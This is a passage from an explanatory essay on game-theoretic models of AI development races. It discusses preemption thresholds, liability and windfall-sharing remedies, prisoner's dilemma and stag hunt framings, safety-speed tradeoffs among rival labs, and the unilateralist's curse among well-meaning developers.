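Tan proposes two ways to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's level. One is a liability for the leader. Because only the leader pays it, it doesn't cancel out of the firm's decision, and the threshold becomes [I + (1 − π) × liability]/[(1 − 2S)π]. In the example, the liability must be 200, or 2D. It has to cover the firm's own loss of 100 as well as its rival's, because the firm's own loss has dropped out of its decision.

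Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller liability still helps. A liability of 50 raises the threshold from 1.1 to 6.7. The leader would post the money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed.

This design differs from the formula, in which the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, that happens one time in ten, so a firm that was certain to forfeit the money would need to post only 20 instead of 200. The proposal is therefore more practical than the 2D figure suggests, provided that the certifier can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

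The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. The share that closes the gap is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example, this share is 10/21, or about 48%, and all three thresholds then equal 23.3. The preemption threshold is only 2.2 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize and 5.6 if it gets 40%. At 49% it is 56, more than twice the planner's. With an equal split, neither rival would ever pay the cost of going first if it could wait for the other. Tan regards too much sharing as a useful margin of safety, since delay does less harm than ruin.

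A windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, could share the prize. A dollar paid to the rival has more effect than a dollar paid to charity, because it makes following more attractive as well as making leading less attractive. In the example, the leader would have to give charities 95% of the prize to get the same effect as giving its rival 48%. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add that firms need a reason to join such a scheme and must believe that the others will pay.

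The two remedies also work together. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the liability needed to raise the threshold to 23.3 falls from 200 to 95.

### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a rival's decision only if holding back does nothing to prevent it. In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, a country that decides not to strike first can expect to survive, so the destruction from a nuclear war deters it from striking. In the AGI model, the follower faces the catastrophe even if it holds back, because Tan assumes that the leader deploys.

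Suppose instead that if a firm holds back, its rival deploys with probability q, and that the rival's system then causes a catastrophe with probability r. With nothing for the follower, the firm should deploy only if the prize is at least

[I + (1 − π − qr)D] / π

The table gives illustrative results for a firm whose own system carries a 10% risk.

| What the firm expects if it holds back | Prize needed, D = 100 | Prize needed, D = 1,000 |
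|---|---|---|
| The rival certainly deploys, at a 10% risk | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The rival deploys with 90% probability, at a 10% risk | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| The rival certainly deploys, but at a 5% risk | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| The rival never deploys | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only in a special case. With even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, a larger catastrophe deters the firm again, and if D is 1,000, the prize it needs to deploy is 11 times as high. If the catastrophe is as bad as extinction, even a small chance that the rival would hold back can outweigh a large prize. But a firm that thinks its rival is less careful has more reason to deploy as D grows.

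Timing matters in a similar way. A firm may gain a lot by waiting if it expects its rival to take several years to move, but almost nothing if it expects the rival to move next week. In Tan's model, safety research lowers the risk at a constant rate, with π = 1 − e^(−λτ) after τ years. If five years of research had brought the risk down to 10%, another three and a half would bring it to 2%. A firm that expected its rival to wait that long should hold back unless the prize today is worth at least 10.

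In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In those cases, a leader that waits does not risk immediate deployment by its rival.

The prize from winning may also be smaller than Tan assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. But a modest consolation prize does little to stop preemption in Tan's example, where the thresholds are low at shares of 25% and 40%. A stronger objection is that the rival might not deploy.

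### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, models two countries that each choose, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

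When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a cost of c. Restraint by both is stable, meaning that neither gains by breaking it alone, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The gain from accelerating alone is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is 30.

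| | Rival is restrained | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is restrained | 60 | 10 |
| Country accelerates | 50 | 30 |

The country does best to be restrained if its rival is. If c were only 10, accelerating alone would yield 70 instead of 60, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would accelerate whatever the other did, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

The right-hand column shows the same cancellation as in Tan. If the rival accelerates, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so it should accelerate however large c is. It is therefore stable for both countries to race in every version of the one-round game. A high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable as well, but it gives neither country a reason to stop if both are already racing.

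Tan's example divides in the same way if the rivals can also choose to do nothing. In the "suicide region" between the preemption and survival thresholds (1.1 and 12.2), a firm that trusts its rival to hold back would lose by deploying. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, and trust alone would be enough to stop the race. Trust would not be enough between 12.2 and the planner's threshold of 23.3, where the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by deploying even if the other held back, though both would do better if neither deployed.

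The larger D is, the less a firm needs to trust its rival to hold back. With a prize of 5 and D at 100, the firm should hold back as long as it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 65%. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96.5%.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag and who settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk is above 10%. A developer with no rival and no costs has the same private cutoff. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

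Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while the preemption model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. This explains why the two models give different answers, but it doesn't show that a race can't be stopped once it has started, because the rival's behaviour is still an assumption.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. If a country breaks an agreement, its rival accelerates from then on. The cheater has an edge for only one round, but both countries face the added danger until AGI arrives. When c is 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can be stable over many rounds. If ordinary AI products earn both countries the same at either pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable unless cheating brings in more than about 8.9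 in extra earnings before the rival responds. If the chance is 50%, any extra earnings are enough to break it. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and the threat of retaliation works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a country may do best to pause even while its rival races. In the model, a win by a racing country carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a country that pauses can still win, more slowly and without that risk. By the paper's formulas, for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing is better even against a rival that races. The shared loss still affects the choice between racing and pausing because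 a country that pauses against a racing rival wins 18% of the time, which lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%.

In Jones's model with γ = 2, extinction would reduce utility by 12 times as much as doubling everyone's income would raise it. A government that valued winning no more than a doubled income would pause even if its rivals did not, but a government that expected to dominate the world might value winning far more.

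### Evidence that could settle the question

Racing by itself doesn't show which game the rivals are playing. Tan notes that China and the United States sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, which fits the preemption model. But it also fits the RAND model, where two countries can be stuck in a race that both would leave if each trusted the other. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can be racing even when going fast isn't clearly good for them.

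Calls for a common limit also don't establish whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. People in either game would want that. After an agreement, rivals in a stag hunt would keep to it without penalties if they could verify each other's restraint, while rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat unless someone punished them.

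Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Complying with it therefore doesn't show whether a company would slow down if its rivals did.

A better test would be for one developer to slow down in a way its rivals could check. If the rivals kept the same speed and took no more care, Tan's premise would look sound. If they slowed too, or spent the extra time on safety, the loss would not fully cancel out. The result depends on how the least worried rival responds. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity can last.

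Estimates of how quickly a rival could catch up would also help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. In the model, if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than being able to deploy at once, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

If both sides paused, their computing power would keep growing, and after two years a follower that secretly restarted could catch up in under six months. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain a pause for about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and a scenario, so they show what inspectors would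 need to measure but don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

More information about rivals can also make a race worse. Tan expects monitoring to calm rivals while neither is close to AGI, but to make them race faster once one learns the other is about to deploy. *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly finds that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners on safety.

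A serious but survivable AI accident would test the cancellation argument more directly. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, because a higher estimate of D doesn't change the preemption threshold. If rivals slowed down after such an accident without new liability or prize-sharing, that prediction would be wrong. If they kept racing, the result would be consistent with both Tan's model and the RAND model, in which fear of a catastrophe doesn't help a country that still expects its rival to accelerate.

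## How rivals, resources and information change the risk taken

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rivals choose only when to deploy. Real developers also choose how much care to take before deploying, and a company with rivals may take less care than it would without them.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

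A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A lone team would win at any level of safety, so it would choose complete safety. All the risk in this model therefore comes from competition, whereas a single developer's wedge comes from its shares of the gains and losses.

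Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable it is. Both choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.75, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team wants to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

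Teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or complete safety (s = 1) if that is more than 1. Below that maximum, safety falls as enmity rises, because winning becomes more valuable. It also falls as the number of teams rises, because each team wins less often and so is hurt less often by its own carelessness.

The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 1.5, as an illustration. It gives the risk of disaster.

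| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

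### What rivals know about each other

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. The second team could win only by dropping all precautions, which would be no better for it than losing. A leader that is further ahead can choose a higher safety level, so the risk is greatest in close races.

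This result depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) lets luck affect who wins. Cutting corners then improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams that know they are far apart take more care. Unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. The paper also allows the loser's system to cause a disaster, which adds to the risk because losers tend to be the teams that cut corners most, and because each team relies partly on the other's precautions.

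Armstrong and his coauthors also have the teams choose only once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a catastrophe is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it. Each firm considers only its own profits, but it can slow down because it expects the other to do the same.

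Suppose that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and that a firm's profits grow by 20% a year if it advances alone at full speed and by 4% if its rival keeps up. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk is below 2%, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 2% and 10%, they may either both race or both keep to a safe pace. Above 10%, perpetual racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

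When the firms do keep to a safe pace, the leader may pause while the follower catches up. The leader loses its advantage, but neither firm then has a reason to sprint. In the middle range, firms show this restraint only if they can soon see each other's progress. If a firm can keep a new model internal for a long time, it can build a large lead before its rival finds out and responds. Information about rivals' progress can therefore make a continuing race safer, even when it would make a one-off race more dangerous.

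### More firms, and more resources for each

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

Past a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose from AGI but races anyway because, as in the preemption model, staying out would not protect it from a catastrophe. Dziuda said in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita added that such firms may want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

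Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the same critical number, and more dangerous when it is above.

A simplified model, made here for illustration, shows how this can happen. The winner gains 1 if AGI is safe, and every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI if resources were scarce, and one year if it had ten times as many.

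| Firms | Average payoff to each firm when AGI arrives (scarce resources) | Risk with scarce resources | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.59 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | +0.15 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | −0.16 | 28% | 29% |

A firm that speeds up is trying to win now instead of letting the race continue. Extra resources can make this more or less attractive, depending on the number of firms. With two firms, each expects to gain if the race continues, because an even chance of winning outweighs the risk of catastrophe. Extra resources bring that gain sooner, which makes it count for more, so the firm has less reason to hurry. With six firms, each has only a one-in-six chance of winning and expects a loss if the race continues. Because extra resources bring that loss sooner, they give the firm more reason to try to win now.

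Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms has a larger effect in this example. One firm holding the combined resources of two well-funded firms would run a 9% risk. The risk would be 21% if two firms shared that pool and 29% if six did.

Gan's model of competing laboratories gives each new laboratory its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed pool. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan considers two reasons why three laboratories race so fast. Each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and each can win a prize by arriving before the others.

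| What drives the three laboratories | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both the prize and the neglected danger | 75% |
| Only the prize | 33% |
| Only the neglected danger | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 6% |

The two forces multiply each other because a laboratory that counts a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed pace of research. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, and the prize accounts for less of the difference. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, so a planner who also counted everyone else's losses could want a risk below 6%.

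Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding rivals. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, the race is most dangerous with two players and becomes safer as more join. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the risk depends only on the least careful player. A new player that is as careful as the others therefore adds no danger. It also weakens the incentive to loosen restrictions, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest with more players. In one version of the contest, a player that makes its technology 1% stronger raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival and by 0.09 points against nine.

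Polborn also co-wrote the model in which more firms mean more risk, so the disagreement is about assumptions. In AI, the effect of more developers on risk depends on whether each one adds a new chance of catastrophe or one reckless developer determines the risk for all. It also depends on whether new firms bring their own chips and staff or take them from existing firms.

### Releasing too early and waiting too long

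Choi and colleagues extend their single-firm model to two firms. As before, each firm can release a system immediately or test it first, and an early release reveals whether the system is safe. The first firm to enter with a safe system keeps a larger share of the market.

Suppose two firms each have a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm with no competitor would earn 1 from a safe system in each of two equally important periods, and an unsafe system would cost it 4.9 in liability. Releasing now would lose it an average of 0.2 × 4.9 − 0.8 = 0.18 in the first period. If testing catches every unsafe system, the two firms together do best to wait.

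But a firm that releases first might keep 75% of the later market instead of 50%. The extra quarter of the market matters only if both systems turn out to be safe. If the systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 80% of the time, and releasing first is worth 0.20. That exceeds the loss of 0.18, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the risks are independent, both systems are safe only 64% of the time, and releasing first is worth 0.16, which is less than the loss.

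With independent risks, a firm would still release early if it expected its rival to do so. Two early entrants would split the market and the first-period loss, so each would lose only 0.09 in that period. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first firm could keep only 60% of the market, the gain would be at most 0.08, and both firms would wait.

Similarity can also cause the opposite error. If the systems are alike and testing is unreliable, a firm can let its rival release first and see whether the rival's system is safe. The next table gives one firm's expected profit over the two periods. It changes the liability to 6.5 and assumes that tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, the first entrant keeps 60% of the market, and the systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

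| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Firm waits | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 0.07 each, although they would earn 0.15 each if both released. The delay hurts the firms, but the public may be better off if an accident would harm it far more than it would cost the firms in liability. If nobody would survive an accident, firms have no motive to wait to learn from a rival's release.

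### The size of the leader's lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing the race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines Jones's first model, in which a planner chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI, with the race between teams. The leader must run the AI long enough to discourage the follower from overtaking. The follower is eventually discouraged because everyone gets richer in the meantime, and a richer follower is less willing to risk its life for more consumption.

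The table gives illustrative results for this set-up with γ = 2, 10% growth, a 1% annual risk of extinction and a loser who consumes 30% less than the winner. (Currie's own figures leave out the extra consumption that a team would get by overtaking.)

| Leader's head start, in years of AI use | Years the leader runs the AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% |
| 5 | 9 | 9% |
| 11 or more | 4.5, the planner's choice | 4% |

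With a one-year head start, the leader accepts odds of extinction about five times as high as the planner would. Both teams would die in a catastrophe, so the extra risk comes entirely from the race.

A large lead is less reassuring if the follower can take more risk to win. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a technology over time, and the one that is behind may catch up. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more powerful one, which improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of disaster. A state that is behind therefore still has some chance of winning if it deploys the more powerful version.

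If the follower is far behind or only moderately hostile, it holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it may deploy a dangerous version because it expects to lose otherwise, and the risk then falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not dare to cheat, and those far behind give up, but one slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win. In their example, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

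Policies that slow a rival, such as American limits on chip exports to China, can therefore raise or lower the danger. They are more likely to lower it if they leave the rival too far behind to gamble.

Making a technology safer can also reduce risk less than expected. Stafford and colleagues show that states may respond to a safety improvement by choosing a more powerful version of the technology, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the risk, although total risk does fall once the technology is safe enough. The laboratories in Gan's model react similarly. If each has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, it also raises the share it spends on research into stronger models from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety spending would leave a 4% risk.

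### Fewer firms, commitments and public projects

Armstrong and his coauthors suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some cases. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of firms and giving extra resources to those that remain, which raises the question of whether governments should subsidise computing power.

Under Polborn's assumptions, however, merging five firms into two would make matters worse, and only a merger into one would remove the race. The remaining firm would still pursue its own profit rather than social welfare. With no competitors, it could charge more and keep a larger share of the gains, which would raise its private cutoff and lead it to accept more risk. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

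A common limit on research speed could remove most of the danger in Gan's model while leaving the firms separate. It would require rivals to cooperate, which competition law restricts. Gan distinguishes agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and notes that American authorities weigh the benefits and harms of joint standards case by case. But the model contains no prices, so it can't show that such cooperation wouldn't harm customers. Each firm would also gain by secretly breaking the limit.

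A firm can try to slow the race alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed leads its rivals to slow down too, and everyone may benefit. Gan finds a much weaker response. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. If the prize is small compared with what the laboratories would earn anyway, a modest slowdown by one makes the others speed up. The firm must also resist the temptation to abandon its commitment when a rival gets close.

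Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also support a government project that puts safety before speed. The Harris School of Public Policy says such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. It also says Switzerland is developing something similar. But the project would add a competitor, and it might draw scarce chips and researchers away from firms that would have used some of them for safety. It must also be able to win without compromising safety. In the race described by Armstrong and his coauthors, a team that insists on complete safety loses to a reckless rival unless it leads by one point of capability, which is two-thirds of the range when µ is 1.5. A government that fell behind would be under pressure to give up the caution that justified the project.

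Publishing every research finding immediately would remove the prize for speed in Gan's model, because no laboratory could get ahead. Each laboratory would also bear all the danger its research added, instead of a third of it, because its findings would advance everyone's models. The laboratories would therefore slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, firms publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the advantage of speed. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

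Choi and colleagues favor reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems, but they doubt that governments have good tools for doing either. They see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, because the correct level of liability would not by itself stop two rivals from releasing systems too early.

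## The unilateralist's curse and the selection of optimists

In the race models, developers take too much risk because each wants the prize for itself. But even if every developer wanted only what was best for everyone and didn't mind who developed the AI first, they could still take too much risk as a group, because the one who most underestimates the danger can go ahead alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, but almost nobody did. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

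### How the most optimistic actor decides

In the model, N actors consider the same act, and any one of them can carry it out. The act has a true value to everyone, V*, which may be negative. Nobody knows V*, so each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

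Suppose that the act is harmful and V* is one standard deviation below zero. The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, and with the bell-shaped errors of the model, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the act by more than that, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

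1 − 0.841^N

This comes to 58% for five actors and 82% for ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates would usually give the right answer. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed the true value by more as the number of actors grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

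The group errs toward acting. If the act were beneficial, with V* one standard deviation above zero, the group would fail to act only if all five actors were too pessimistic, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000.

The same arithmetic gives the risk that a group of well-meaning AI developers would accept. Suppose every laboratory deploys if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at 4.9% or less, the limit for Jones's planner with γ = 2, 10% growth and no medical benefit. Suppose also that each laboratory's estimate of the odds is too high or too low, typically by a factor of two in one case and ten in the other. The table gives the true risk at which there is an even chance that at least one laboratory deploys.

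| Typical error in the odds | 1 laboratory | 5 laboratories | 10 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4.9% | 10% | 13% |
| Factor of 10 | 4.9% | 41% | 62% |

With errors of a factor of ten, five laboratories that share the planner's values behave like one laboratory that accepts odds 13 times as high as the planner would accept. This distortion is smaller than the factor of 43 for the self-interested company in the earlier illustration, but it arises without self-interest.

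Errors of that size are plausible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of AI risk ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of doom and different assumptions about how AI will develop, so the spread overstates disagreement about any one question.

### Shared errors and vetoes

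The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories read the same papers, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The next table, also illustrative, returns to a harmful act whose value is one standard deviation below zero and allows the errors to be correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 would mean they are identical.

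| Correlation of errors | At least one of five acts | At least one of ten acts | The average of five estimates favours acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 30% | 15% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because extra actors add fewer new opinions. With identical errors, a hundred laboratories would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance would stay at 16%. But pooling opinions no longer corrects a mistake that everyone makes, as the last column shows.

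Agreement among similar judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 advisers on a panel are wrong about once in 20 million questions if they judge independently, but about 1.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.5.

The curse reverses when any one actor can block an action. If five actors each hold a veto over a beneficial act whose value is one standard deviation above zero, at least one of them wrongly blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good. Requiring several governments to each approve an AI system would create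 the same bias towards caution.

### Three remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence, apply a stricter threshold to their own estimates, or defer to the group. The table compares several rules in an illustrative calculation with five actors whose errors are independent. It covers one harmful and one beneficial act, each with a value one standard deviation from zero.

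| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on a positive estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Acting on the average estimate requires everyone to share what they know. This can be slow, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing is itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish instructions for making a lethal virus. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their test results private. People who have seen the same evidence may still disagree.

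Actors can adopt a stricter threshold for acting without communicating. Before acting, each asks what the act is probably worth if everyone else's estimate is lower than its own, because its decision matters only in that case. If good and bad acts are equally common and their values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of two actors should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four for at least one standard deviation.

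The actor has to know roughly how many others there are, and the others have to be equally strict. If one of the five ignores the threshold of 1 and acts on any positive estimate, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead rises from 11% to 23%, and that actor accounts for most of the risk.

People who defer to the group can hold any opinion as long as they don't act on it alone. Biologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. But deference works only if there is a group decision to defer to. Where no international rule exists, the curse still applies between countries even if everyone follows national law, because the most optimistic country decides for the world.

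The historical record gives the strongest reason to doubt the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Many scientific and political advances also began with people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made history worse, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight, but that it may no longer be one. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), adds that the good record may be luck. If the results of science tend to be good or bad together, centuries of good results from bold decisions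 could reflect a single lucky outcome.

The record is an even weaker guide to acts that could cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record the failures. The record does count against using the principle for ordinary inventions, where other people can correct a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who should pass on a promising malaria drug that may have side effects, because years of trials will catch a bad drug. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

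### Who becomes a developer

A majority vote does well in the table because the five voters have unbiased opinions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may fail if only those able to act can vote. Some people could have acquired the ability but chose not to, because they thought the act was a bad idea.

For AI, the selection of optimists could matter more than the curse itself. Suppose 100 people have the talent and money to found an AI company. Building advanced AI would be harmful, and their estimates of its value are normally distributed around the true value, which is one standard deviation below zero. About 16 people overestimate the value enough to think AI worth building, and they found companies. A vote among the companies would be unanimously in favour, although 84 of the 100 people were against. Merging the 16 companies into one wouldn't help, because whoever ran it would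 also be an optimist.

People who think the risk is small are more likely to found, join and fund AI companies, so the companies are more optimistic than the population they draw from. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, which requires several actors, this selection effect can lead even a single company to take too much risk.

Motivated reasoning has a similar effect but happens later. A person may join a company with an accurate view of the risk and gradually come to think it smaller, because their salary, shares and friendships make that belief comfortable. Bostrom and colleagues note that any such bias towards optimism is separate from the curse but adds to it. If everyone's estimates are on average one standard deviation too high, a single actor takes the harmful action half the time, and at least one of five does so 97% of the time.

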